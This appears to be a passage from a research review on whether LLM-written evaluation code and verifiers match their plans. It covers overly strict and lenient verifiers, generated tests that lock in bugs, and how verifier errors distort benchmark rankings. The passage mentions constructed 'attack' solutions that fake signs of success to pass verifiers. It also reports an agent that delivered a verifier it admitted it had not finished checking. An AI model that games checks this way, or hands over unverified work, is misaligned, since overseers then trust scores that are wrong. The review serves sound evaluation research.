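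The result also partly reflects length. The judge's instructions listed conciseness as a virtue and code at twice the necessary length as a warning sign, and plan-then-code's programs were more than twice as long as those from direct coding. Someone who has to maintain the code may well share that preference, but it isn't evidence of which program measures the right thing. On metric relevance, direct coding still had 78.8% with Sonnet, although that rubric penalises redundant metrics and plan-then-code had more metrics.

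This comparison could not include plan-code alignment, because direct coding has no plan. The comparison does support the claim that an unguided planning step can make an evaluation worse. The claim that long plans cause code to drift from the plan has weaker support, because nobody varied plan length alone. EvalAgent's short plans came with templates, an instruction to follow the plan exactly and a target of 200 to 400 lines of code, any of which could have kept the code closer to the plan.

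### The number of metrics

In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues varied the size of the task by asking for evaluation code with exactly one, three or five metrics, and measured Eval@1 with Sonnet 4.5.

| Method | 1 metric | 3 metrics | 5 metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct coding | 55% | 50% | 30% |
| Plan-then-code | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| EvalAgent | 60% | 55% | 65% |

They argue that each new metric adds trace-reading code and dependencies between metrics, so there are more ways to fail. EvalAgent avoids this because it includes reusable code for reading traces. The percentages are consistent with 20 evaluations per cell. If so, direct coding fell from 11 successes to 6, which could easily be chance. EvalAgent's lead over direct coding at five metrics, 13 to 6, is less likely to be chance.

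The same multiplication would affect drift, so a small drop in reliability on each metric would greatly reduce the share of plans implemented in full. In the last section's invented example, a model that was faithful on 95% of metrics fully implemented 54% of twelve-metric plans. At 90%, again with independent metrics, that share would drop to 0.9¹² ≈ 28%, so most of the twelve-metric programs would contain some drift. For three-metric plans, the share would be 0.9³ ≈ 73%.

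Real metrics are unlikely to be independent. If they were, direct coding's rate would fall from 55% with one metric to about 5% (0.55⁵) with five, but the observed rate with five was 30%. Metrics in the same program usually share the function that reads the traces, so they tend to work or fail together. If drift also clusters, more than 28% of twelve-metric programs would be entirely faithful, and the rest would contain more unfaithful metrics on average. The average across all programs would still be 1.2 unfaithful metrics.

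### Errors that become zeros

Suppose a program for the invented refund shop uses a simplified check that the agent looked up the order before paying:

```
try:
    calls = [step["tool_name"] for step in run.trace]
    score = 1 if calls.index("look_up_order") < calls.index("issue_refund") else 0
except Exception:
    score = 0
```

If the traces store each tool's name under `name` instead of `tool_name`, the second line raises an error on every run. The last two lines catch the error, and every run scores 0. The plan uses a zero to mean that the agent paid without checking, but these zeros mean that the program couldn't read the trace.

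Zhou and colleagues found that planning led plan-then-code to write programs with broader exception handling. This prevented crashes, but the programs often produced all-zero metrics because they expected a different trace format. The researchers based this finding on inspecting programs, but they give no count and didn't remove the handlers to see what would change. Without such handling, EvalAgent's code with Haiku crashed when it treated text timestamps as numbers, but an engineer can at least see from a crash that something is wrong.

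Eval@1 counts all-zero results as a failure, so it would catch the mistake with `tool_name`. It would probably miss a second fault in the same snippet. When the agent looks up an order, finds it too old and correctly refuses the refund, the trace contains no `issue_refund` call. The search for that call raises an error, and the run scores 0. In the shop's forty test conversations, up to ten correct refusals could score 0 this way, while the other thirty scores look reasonable.

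### Tests that copy the program

Coding agents often write tests for their own code. These tests could catch drift if their expected results came from the plan. But if the model works out the expected results by reading the program, the tests will pass even where the program departs from the plan. For the two-line refund scorer, a model could write a test that feeds in the reply from the good run, about the 12-day-old kettle, and expects a score of 0. That test would pass and make the mistake look deliberate.

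*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) studied this problem in ordinary software. It gave models a correct assertion, the line of a test that states the expected result, along with either a correct or a faulty version of the program. The models, which are now old, accepted correct assertions less often when the program was faulty. DeepSeek V3, given the whole class and its documentation, accepted 55% of them when the program was correct and 39% when it was faulty.

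Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured the effect on complete tests, using 318 Java methods with real bugs and their later fixes. They had 11 models write tests from each version, then ran every test on both. When the models saw the buggy version, 3.84% of their tests passed on the bug and failed on the fix, compared with 0.46% when they saw the fixed version. The share of tests that exposed the bug rose from 2.98% with the buggy version to 8.51% with the fixed one. In one example, a method should have treated two pieces of text as equal whenever their characters matched. The buggy version returned false if the two were stored as different types, and the model wrote a test that expected false.

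Using a better model may not prevent this problem. Models that wrote a larger share of bug-finding tests when given fixed code also tended to write a larger share of misleading tests when given buggy code (correlation 0.72).

Zhao and colleagues then tried giving the models a written specification, which the models themselves had produced from the buggy code:

| What the model saw | Tests that assert the bug | Tests that expose the bug |
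|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Buggy code and specification | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Specification only | 2.69% | 4.50% |

Adding the specification hardly helped while the code was still visible. If evaluation code behaves the same way, an agent that tests a scorer should work from the plan and not see the scorer. The plan also has an advantage over these specifications because it is written before the code, whereas a specification derived from faulty code can inherit the fault. Even with an improved prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced the bug in 48 of its 318 specifications, and those 48 accounted for 24 of the 43 methods that got misleading tests.

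The rule for accepting tests also matters. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) injected small faults into 145 past code changes from three Python projects and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the faulty versions. Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests enforced the fault and 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. The researchers attribute this to the model, which treats the code as a statement of intent, and to the usual procedure, which keeps only tests that pass on the current code and so discards those that reveal a fault. The fault-revealing tests appear in the results only because the researchers kept tests that were still failing after six attempts.

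The study doesn't separate the two causes. Its rate of fault-enforcing tests is well above the 3.84% in the Java study. The acceptance rule could be one reason, but the two studies also used different languages, faults and models. The rule creates the same pressure that a coding agent faces if it is allowed to stop as soon as its evaluation runs.

Such tests tend to stay in place. Charoosaei and colleagues followed them through later changes to the projects, and 83% to 91% still accepted the same fault at the end. An engineer who corrects a scorer that departs from the plan could therefore see a test fail and conclude that the correction was wrong.

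Both 2026 studies compared tests with a corrected program, and neither involved an evaluation plan. They are good experimental evidence about tests, but they apply to drift only by analogy. They also mostly explain why drift would persist rather than why it starts, because someone has to write the faulty scorer first.

A coding agent could also cause drift by copying a mistake from the agent it is evaluating. The coding agents in the Amazon study read the evaluated agent's code and usually its traces. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly allows refunds for 60 days when the plan says 30. A coding agent might copy the 60-day limit into the scorer, which would then miss the error. If it had copied the limit into the plan, the code would match the plan and the mistake would not be drift.

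### Are plans or code the bigger problem in ordinary programming?

A wrong program can come from a bad plan or from bad coding of a good one. In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had one model write a plan for a programming problem and another write the code, then swapped their roles. They scored each pair by Pass@1, the share of problems where the pair's single attempt passed the benchmark's tests. These are the results for two of the stronger models on LiveCodeBench, a set of 175 Python problems.

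| | Plan by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Plan by GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| **Code by DeepSeek-V4-Pro** | 50.7% | 72.2% |
| **Code by GPT-5.6-Sol** | 60.0% | 66.9% |

For these two models, the plan was a bigger problem than the coding. Compared with using DeepSeek for both planning and coding, using GPT only for the planning added 21.5 points, and using it only for the coding added 9.3. On a second benchmark, Code2Bench, the gains were 4.0 and 0.3 points.

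With small models, coding ability can matter as much as the plan. Qwen3-4B solved 24.6% of the LiveCodeBench problems without a plan and 50.1% with plans from GPT-5.6-Sol. With the same plans, Gemma-3-4B, a model of similar size, improved only from 18.9% to 26.1%. In one problem that Wang and colleagues examined, Qwen3-8B wrote a sound plan based on sorting and counting but failed to turn it into correct code, while another model of the same size succeeded with that plan. This one case is the closest the study comes to showing drift.

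Planning also sometimes lowered the solve rate in this study. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 65.1% of the problems directly but only 56.6% when it wrote its own plan first, which resembles Sonnet's results in the Amazon study. However, the researchers in this study had switched off the models' optional thinking modes, which may have made it harder to recover from a poor plan.

Pass@1 measures whether the program is correct, not whether it follows the plan, so a coding model that ignores a bad plan and solves the problem anyway counts as a success. The study's results therefore don't show how much drift comes from the plan and how much from the coding. Its plans were also unusually concrete. The prompt asked for a plan that another programmer could implement, covering data structures, control flow and edge cases in order. The career assistant's plan, by contrast, called for an expert's rating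 that the program had no way to obtain. An evaluation plan that states how the code will get each number leaves the coding model fewer gaps to fill. This would plausibly reduce drift, but it still needs to be tested directly.

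## Are generated checks too strict or too lenient, and what does that do to scores?

Evaluation code that departs from its plan can fail work that the plan would pass, or the reverse. Nobody appears to have measured which error is more common in code written from an evaluation plan. The closest evidence comes from Yin and colleagues, who compared generated verifiers with a task instruction rather than a plan. They found that the verifiers reject valid solutions much more often than they accept invalid ones.

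### Measuring both kinds of error

VerifierBench, which appeared in October 2026, has 222 tasks from six existing agent benchmarks. In 95 of them the solution is a set of function calls, in 80 it is a series of actions in an environment such as a shop's order system, and in 47 it is a change to a software project. A coding agent gets the same instruction and environment it would get to do the task itself, then writes a verifier for other agents' solutions.

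The researchers ran the verifiers on 4,993 solutions that the coding agents had not seen. The 1,566 valid ones include a reference solution for every task and variants that use another format or method. The 3,427 invalid ones include unfinished work, near misses and 798 attacks, which are designed to pass without doing the task, for example by exploiting something the verifier doesn't check or by faking signs of success. An audit called Verifier4Verifier had already screened the tasks and solutions for errors.

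The true positive rate (TPR) is the percentage of valid solutions that a verifier passes. The true negative rate (TNR) is the percentage of invalid solutions that it fails. If the verifier crashes or runs out of time, it gets no credit for that solution. Yin and colleagues average both rates over tasks and combine them:

normalized balanced accuracy = TPR + TNR − 100

A perfect verifier scores 100. A verifier that passes everything scores 0 because it has a TPR of 100 but a TNR of 0. A verifier that fails everything also scores 0.

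### Valid solutions are the weak point

Yin and colleagues ran 19 models in the same harness, the software that runs a model as an agent. These seven include the highest and lowest value of each rate.

| Model | Valid solutions passed (TPR) | Invalid solutions failed (TNR) | Normalized balanced accuracy | Attacks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 | 13.5% |
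| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 52.9 | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 | 10.1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 | 3.7% |

All 19 models had a lower true positive rate (21.1% to 70.2%) than true negative rate (79.2% to 96.3%). Crashes explain at most part of the gap, because 57.1% to 100% of the valid solutions that didn't pass, depending on the model, got an explicit fail.

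The harness made a large difference to scores. GPT-6 Astra came first in the common harness, but Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code had the best result overall, scoring 66.2 with a TPR of 75.8% and a TNR of 90.4%. GPT-5.6-sol scored 52.9 in the common harness and only 26.2 in OpenAI's Codex. In one shopping task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to verify that an agent had exchanged a pair of earbuds. In Claude Code, it carried out the exchange, recorded the resulting state of the shop's system and used that state for comparison. Its verifier accepted all nine valid solutions. In the common harness, it relied on replaying an exchange that it had never managed to run, and its verifier rejected all nine. Each combination of model and harness wrote its verifiers only once, so small differences between scores mean little.

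The type of task mattered even more. Averaged over the 19 models, TPR was 79.2% for function calls, 40.2% for software changes and 27.7% for tasks that act on an environment. TNR stayed between 85% and 91% for all three. On function calls, eight models had a higher TPR than TNR. Strictness seems to come mostly from tasks where the verifier must work out what happened in an environment or a codebase, although the three groups also come from different benchmarks.

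A verifier can pass few attacks because it rejects most solutions, so the rate of passed attacks should be read alongside the TPR, the share of valid solutions that pass. On the environment tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's verifiers passed none of the attacks, but they also passed only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

### Verifiers that reject everything

Most false rejections come from verifiers that failed every solution for their task, valid or not. For nine models with task-by-task records, such verifiers caused 87.9% to 96.0% of the false rejections. The average TPR doesn't show this pattern, because it could be the same if every verifier were moderately strict.

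A separate run of GPT-6 Astra makes it possible to estimate how the other verifiers did. In that run TPR was 64.0% and TNR was 95.0%, and 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected everything. Those 75 add nothing to the TPR and a perfect 100 to the TNR. The remaining 147 verifiers must therefore have had these average rates:

- TPR = 64.0 × 222 / 147 ≈ 97%
- TNR = (95.0 × 222 − 75 × 100) / 147 ≈ 92%

Leaving out the verifiers that reject everything was bound to raise the TPR, but not necessarily to 97%. Three more runs of the same model with other settings had TPRs of 97% to 98% and TNRs of 89% to 90%. So about a third of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers were useless, and the rest were fairly accurate but slightly too lenient.

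One wrong condition can make a verifier useless. Like the credit-card verifier described earlier, the verifier for another banking task failed all nine valid solutions because it didn't allow for the same harmless query.

In a shopping task, the verifier had to recognise an order that contained three office items. It searched the item names for words such as "laptop", "keyboard", "chair" and "headset", but not "headphones". The order contained a keyboard, a chair and headphones, so the verifier counted only two office items and failed all nine valid solutions. The trip planner's verb list had the opposite problem, since it could give a high score to a bad itinerary.

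### Why self-testing didn't catch the errors

The coding agents could test their verifiers on solutions they made up themselves. Yin and colleagues read the code and traces of 16 faulty verifiers to find out why those tests had not helped. They chose the 16 to explain failures, so the sample can't show how common each cause is.

For eight of the 16, the agent never saw a complete valid solution pass. In the credit-card case, the agent wrote an example valid solution, but the verifier failed it because the agent had used up its allowance of runs in the environment. The agent acknowledged that it had not finished checking whether valid solutions pass, but delivered the verifier anyway. More runs might not have exposed the fault, because the agent's example also left out the harmless query.

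For the other eight, the self-tests passed because the agent's examples were based on the same mistaken assumption as the verifier. One verifier, which checked repairs to the Python web framework Django, rejected any repair that edited a file named `__init__.py`. This was presumably to stop cheating, but such files can contain ordinary source code. The agent tested the verifier with a repair to `query.py`, which passed. The verifier rejected all four hidden valid repairs because each edited an `__init__.py` file.

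In that case, the stricter verifier caught no more invalid repairs than a more lenient one. In Claude Code, the same model wrote a verifier that protected the project's test files but allowed changes to ordinary source code. This verifier passed all four valid repairs, and both verifiers rejected all ten invalid ones.

### More reasoning barely helped

Yin and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Astra at low and high reasoning effort. High effort raised normalized balanced accuracy by 0.5 points in the common harness and lowered it by 1.3 points in Claude Code.

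A cap on testing may have hidden some of the benefit. On the 127 tasks that involve an environment or a codebase, the agent could run code in the environment 20 times per task, for exploration and testing combined. In the common harness, it used up these runs on 4 tasks at low effort and 77 at high effort. In Claude Code, it used them up on 21 tasks at low effort and 98 at high effort. On 30 of 32 customer-service tasks in the common harness, the high-effort agent used up its runs before writing a first version of the verifier.

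The cap didn't apply to function calls, so it can't explain those results. High effort in the common harness led the verifiers to pass 63 more valid function-call solutions but also 128 more invalid ones, and they stopped passing only three invalid ones. The extra reasoning made them more lenient without making them much better at telling valid from invalid solutions.

### Does strictness appear elsewhere?

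Zhang and colleagues also found that generated verifiers err mainly by rejecting correct solutions. Their agents worked from task statements, and the researchers treated existing benchmarks' official verdicts as correct after screening them. On Terminal-Bench, their own system gave a verdict on 182 of 189 candidate solutions but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The study shares three authors with VerifierBench, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

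Zhang and colleagues also tested what makes verifiers strict. The system's instructions include nine general principles, one of which is to make each check as loose as possible while still separating correct from wrong solutions. When the researchers removed the principles but kept the extra information about evidence and company rules, the agent wrote more checks on customer-service tasks and rejected more correct solutions. Agreement with the official verdicts fell from 0.787 to 0.250, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A plain coding agent with neither the principles nor the extra information scored 0.563, so knowing more about the requirements made the verifiers worse when the agent had no guidance on how strictly to check them.

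Official verifiers, by contrast, tend to be too lenient. Zhang and colleagues found that for 33 of 146 customer-service tasks, the official verifier accepted at least one solution with a missing step or a slightly wrong value. On those tasks, it rejected an average of 53% of such solutions. A generated verifier that is correctly stricter than the official one can therefore look wrong when compared with it, although the researchers tried to prevent this by excluding tasks with known faults.

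*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for reviving old software, reports 28 defects in the benchmark's own verifiers. 24 of them caused false rejections and 2 caused false acceptances. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. The ratio may exaggerate how strict the verifiers were, since researchers are more likely to investigate a surprising failure than a pass. Even so, low scores caused by an overly strict verifier can easily be mistaken for a weak model.

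### Checks on a single function

Studies of simpler checks report different results. One such check is a post-condition, which is a condition that a program's output must satisfy. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the output must be in the list and no element may exceed it. A post-condition that omits the first requirement would accept 20 as the largest of 5, 2 and 10. One that also requires the output to be positive would reject −2 as the largest of −5, −2 and −10.

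*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) tested how well 24 models write such conditions. The models are old, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash among the newest. Each model received a description of a program and a few example inputs and outputs, and wrote the condition as a Python function. There were 40 programs, with ten attempts at each. The researchers compared every condition with their own hand-written one on a set of correct and incorrect outputs. This again tested whether the code matched a description of the task, not an evaluation plan.

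The false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that a condition rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts. These correspond to 100 − TPR and 100 − TNR, except that crashing conditions count separately. Both rates were generally low. The median false positive rate was 5% for Claude 3 Haiku and zero for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even for the best models, one of the rates exceeded 25% on some programs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best overall, with a 78% chance of a fully correct condition on a single attempt, counting conditions on inputs as well as outputs.

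A lenient condition is easy to miss without enough test cases. Of the post-conditions written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed all the hand-written tests, 9.6% failed when Prasetya and colleagues added automatically generated tests. They regard accepting a wrong output as more dangerous than rejecting a correct one, because a developer will investigate a false alarm and fix the condition. That reasoning may not hold for a large automated evaluation, where nobody looks at individual failures.

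Generated checks can be too lenient in one setting and too strict in another. *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on writing conditions for both the inputs and the outputs of programs. A set of conditions counts as correct only if it accepts every valid test, and as complete only if it rejects every invalid one. For single functions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's conditions were correct on 88.1% of tasks and complete on 52.8%, so they were too lenient more often than too strict. For functions inside real software projects, they were correct on 30.8% and complete on 53.0%, so they were too strict more often than too lenient.

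The scoring may explain part of this reversal. For single functions, each task has about 100 valid tests and 118 invalid ones. For software projects, conditions have to accept about 123 valid runs but reject only about three invalid ones, so being complete is much easier than being correct. Chen and colleagues also found that many of the failures in projects came from conditions that didn't connect properly to the surrounding code. Because the scoring is all-or-nothing, their percentages are not comparable with TPR and TNR.

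These studies suggest that generated checks become too strict when they depend on details of an environment or codebase that the model has not fully understood. Checks of a single input and output are more likely to omit a requirement and be too lenient. Evaluation code for agents can contain both kinds of check, so it can have both kinds of error.

### How errors change a pass rate

Suppose a system truly solves a share *p* of a benchmark's tasks, and a verifier scores its solutions. The measured pass rate is made up of valid solutions that the verifier accepts and invalid ones that it wrongly accepts. With TPR and TNR written as fractions,

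measured pass rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × (1 − TNR).

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses the same equation for an LLM judge that marks answers right or wrong. The equation also has a more convenient form:

measured pass rate = (1 − TNR) + *p* × (TPR + TNR − 1).

The last bracket is normalized balanced accuracy divided by 100. For GPT-6 Astra's verifiers in the common harness, with a TPR of 67.4% and a TNR of 94.6%, it is 0.62. Two systems that truly solve 60% and 40% of the tasks would then have these measured rates:

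- 0.60 × 0.674 + 0.40 × 0.054 = 42.6%
- 0.40 × 0.674 + 0.60 × 0.054 = 30.2%

The 20-point gap shrinks to 12.4 points (20 × 0.62). The better system still ranks first, but random variation can more easily hide the smaller gap. If the tasks are independent, about two and a half times as many are needed to detect the difference equally reliably.

Verifier errors raise some scores and lower others. A system that solves nothing would score 5.4% from false acceptances alone, while a perfect one would score 67.4%. The measured score is too high for systems that truly solve less than about 14% of the tasks and too low for those that solve more. If a verifier accepts everything or rejects everything, all systems get the same score.

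This calculation gives expected scores and rests on three assumptions:

- The verifier has the same TPR and TNR for both systems.
- The rates that Yin and colleagues measured on constructed solutions also hold for the solutions that real systems produce.
- Every invalid solution that doesn't get a fail gets a pass. That is nearly true for GPT-6 Astra's verifiers, which gave no verdict on only 10 of the 3,427 invalid solutions. For models whose verifiers crash more often, 1 − TNR overstates the false acceptances.

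### How a ranking can reverse

The assumption of equal rates is the one most likely to fail. Suppose that TNR is still 94.6% for both systems, but the verifier passes only 40% of the better system's valid solutions and 90% of the worse system's. The measured rates become:

- better system: 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.054 = 26.2%
- worse system: 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.054 = 39.2%

The worse system now leads by 13 points. With the other numbers unchanged, the ranking reverses whenever the TPR for the better system is below about 62%.

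The 40% and 90% figures are invented, but a real verifier could easily treat two systems differently. The Django verifier would fail every repair by a system that edits `__init__.py` and could pass equally good repairs by a system that edits `query.py`.

A ranking can reverse even if the verifiers treat both systems identically on every type of task. On function calls, GPT-6 Astra's verifiers had a TPR of 92.8% and a TNR of 90.2%. On tasks that act on an environment, the rates were 31.0% and 98.1%. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of both types, and two invented systems have different strengths:

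| | Function calls solved | Environment tasks solved | True pass rate | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 40% | 80% | 60% | 34.1% |
| System B | 70% | 10% | 40% | 36.4% |

Most of System A's valid solutions are for tasks where the verifiers tend to reject valid solutions, so it scores lower than System B. Across the whole benchmark, the verifiers pass about 52% of System A's valid solutions and 85% of System B's.

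Fiedler reports a case in which grading reversed the ranking of two models, although the grader was an LLM judge and not generated code. The two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, saw their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. Gemma answered 76.6% of the questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%, but the judge's verdicts put Gemma at 69.9% and Qwen at 82.6%. On a separate set of questions with known answers, the judge had accepted 74.6% of Gemma's correct responses and 98.8% of Qwen's. Some of those rejections may have been reasonable, because a model can choose the correct answer after poor reasoning, but the verdicts were still a misleading measure of accuracy.

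### Correcting the score

If TPR and TNR are known, the equation can be solved for the true pass rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the result, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

*p* = (measured pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

For the system that truly solves 60% and scores 42.6%, the correction gives (0.426 + 0.946 − 1) / 0.62 = 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that the correction is exact when both rates are known. In practice, someone has to estimate them by hand-labelling a sample of solutions. If the verifier is poor, the correction also magnifies any error in the measured score. For Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini's verifiers, the denominator is about 0.11, so a one-point error in the measured score becomes an error of about nine points in the corrected score.

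Correcting two systems' scores with the same TPR and TNR can make a false ranking look more convincing. In the invented example with TPRs of 40% and 90%, an engineer who knows only the average TPR of 67.4% and TNR of 94.6% would apply them to both systems. The measured scores of 26.2% and 39.2% would become 33.5% and 54.6%, increasing the worse system's lead from 13 points to 21.

The same thing happened in Fiedler's biology comparison. Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead of Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates from Qwen's answers and applied them to both models, Gemma appeared to be 33.0 points behind. Estimating separate rates for each model removed Qwen's false lead, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful, running from Gemma 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead.

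Another method, which did better, starts from each model's accuracy on a hand-labelled sample and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine that figure, giving them little weight if the judge is poor. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

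## Can the mismatch be found by reading the plan and the code together?

The obvious way to look for plan-code drift is to compare the plan with the code. A language model can do this for a few cents, but it may not do it well. The judges in the Amazon study had both texts but matched the experts' majority verdict on alignment in only 60% of pairs. Research on similar tasks shows that models overlook real mismatches in long programs and report mismatches in short programs that are correct.

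### Checking one claim at a time

A reviewer who asks whether a program follows its plan gets one answer to what may be a dozen questions. It is more useful to split the plan into separate claims about the code, find the code responsible for each, and label the result. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, do this for scientific papers and their code, and their four labels also suit evaluation plans:

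- **Matched:** the code clearly does what the claim states.
- **Partial:** the code does only part of it, or does it only under some conditions.
- **Mismatched:** the code does something materially different.
- **Missing:** the reviewer can find no relevant code.

The reviewer then goes through the code in search of behaviour that the plan never mentions.

Suppose the managers of the invented refund shop expand their plan to three metrics: whether the agent confirmed eligibility before paying, whether it refunded the right amount, and how clearly it explained each refusal. The review might look like this:

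| Claim in the plan | What the code does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| An LLM judge decides from the trace whether the agent confirmed eligibility before paying | Searches the final reply for "refund" and "eligible" | Mismatched |
| The refund equals the price of the returned item | Compares the refund with the order total, which is right only if the customer returns the whole order | Partial |
| An LLM judge rates the explanation of each refusal from 1 to 5 | Defines the judge in a file that the main program never uses | Missing |
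| The evaluation covers all forty conversations | Loads all forty | Matched |
| None | Averages response time into the total score | Unplanned |

An unused file can make a missing metric look implemented, so it is safer to trace the code backwards from the final score. Nothing in the plan would lead a reviewer to look for the response time, so they are likely to find it only in a separate pass through the code.

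The eligibility claim should be two claims, one about the method (an LLM judge) and one about the evidence (the trace). Tu and colleagues require their auditing model to report two problems separately if someone could fix one while the other remained.

### BenchGuard

In April 2026, Tu and colleagues published BenchGuard, the automated audit that found the contradiction over drug names described earlier. For each benchmark task, BenchGuard gives a language model the instruction, the reference solution, the evaluation script and details of the software environment. With a single prompt, it has the model work out what the instruction requires, trace the reference solution and the script line by line, look for gaps in the instruction and faults in the environment, and merge duplicate findings. The model must cite evidence for each finding. The comparison is again with a task instruction, not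 an evaluation plan.

All five models in the study caught the drug-name contradiction when they also had an agent's attempt at the task. But the contradiction doesn't show whether the instruction or the script is wrong. Tu and colleagues suggest either changing the script to accept the SMILES strings that the instruction requires or changing the instruction to require names, and someone who knows the task's purpose has to choose.

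BenchGuard's audits of ScienceAgentBench found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed. Working from the benchmark's files alone, Claude Opus 4.6 identified ten of the 12, and each of the other four models identified seven. These figures probably overstate how well the models detect defects, because the count excludes any defect that every audit missed.

BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, provides a fairer test. Human experts had independently reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 issues. This is how many of the issues the models identified exactly:

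| Rule for counting an issue as found | Issues found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| At least one of the five models | 20 of 24 | 83.3% |
| At least two of the five | 15 of 24 | 62.5% |
| At least three of the five | 11 of 24 | 45.8% |

All five audits together cost $14.38. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, following BenchGuard's method by itself, also found 20 issues, as many as the five models combined. The exact count depends on which LLM judges whether a finding describes the same problem as an expert's issue. With two other LLM judges, the five-model total was 19 and 17.

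These results provide little evidence about evaluation code in particular. Of the 24 BIXBench issues, 21 were instructions that left out something important, three were errors in reference solutions, and none was a fault in an evaluation script. Tu and colleagues classify only one of the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects, the drug case, as an evaluation fault. The 83.3% therefore mostly measures how well models notice a vague instruction, which is a different skill from noticing that a scorer departs from a clear instruction.

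### Findings that the experts hadn't listed

The five models made 383 findings on the 50 BIXBench tasks, and 272 of them matched none of the experts' issues. Tu and colleagues sorted all 272:

- 112 were complaints about scoring that showed no actual harm to a score;
- 48 disputed defensible scientific choices;
- 44 asked for information that the environment already supplied;
- 44 were reasonable clarifications that would not affect scoring;
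- 24 pointed to a contradiction that would change an answer.

The last 24 reduce to five distinct problems, because several models reported the same ones. Two are in the scoring. One evaluator strips the minus sign from answers, and another task has a numerical range the wrong way round. In a third, the reference solution drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models reported this problem, but the experts had not. Tu and colleagues checked all five problems by hand but describe them as possible inconsistencies, since the benchmark's authors had not confirmed them.

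People still have to sort the findings. The unmatched ones included the faulty minus sign, but a team that acted on all of them would have spent most of its time on things that weren't broken. Sorting the whole set took less than an hour. The models' confidence scores are a poor substitute for this sorting because nobody has calibrated them. Some decisions also depend on facts outside the files, such as whether the author had a good scientific reason to drop those samples.

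People had already reviewed both benchmarks. ScienceAgentBench's creators and nine subject experts had checked it in several rounds. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who have built a solution see its choices as obvious and stop noticing that the instruction never states them. If so, whoever wrote an evaluation plan may be a poor choice as the code's only reviewer. After the ScienceAgentBench team repaired problems that BenchGuard had flagged, five published scores changed by between −1.9 and +2.0 points, so the faults had raised some systems' scores and lowered others.

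### Models that reject correct code

BenchGuard's prompt tells the model to find bugs, but a model may report bugs in code that has none. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models a task description and a correct program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, GPT-4o wrongly answered no for 47.6% of the programs. When the prompt also asked it to explain and fix any problem, the error rate rose to 89.0%. The same change raised the rate from 40.9% to 47.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 22.0% to 33.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

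In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) paired each correct program with a faulty one and tested five models, because a study that uses only correct programs can't distinguish a careful reviewer from one that approves everything. Each cell below gives the share of correct HumanEval programs a model rejected, followed by the share of faulty ones it accepted.

| Model | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
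|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0.0% | 73.2% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 14.6% | 48.8% / 4.9% |

Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects. Asking for an explanation and a fix made all five models reject more correct code than a plain yes-or-no question did, here and on the study's two other benchmarks. The models usually accepted less of the faulty code too, but the increase in wrong rejections was large. On the normalized balanced accuracy used in the last section, where 100 is perfect and 0 is useless, GPT-4o dropped from 71 to 27 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 71 to 63.

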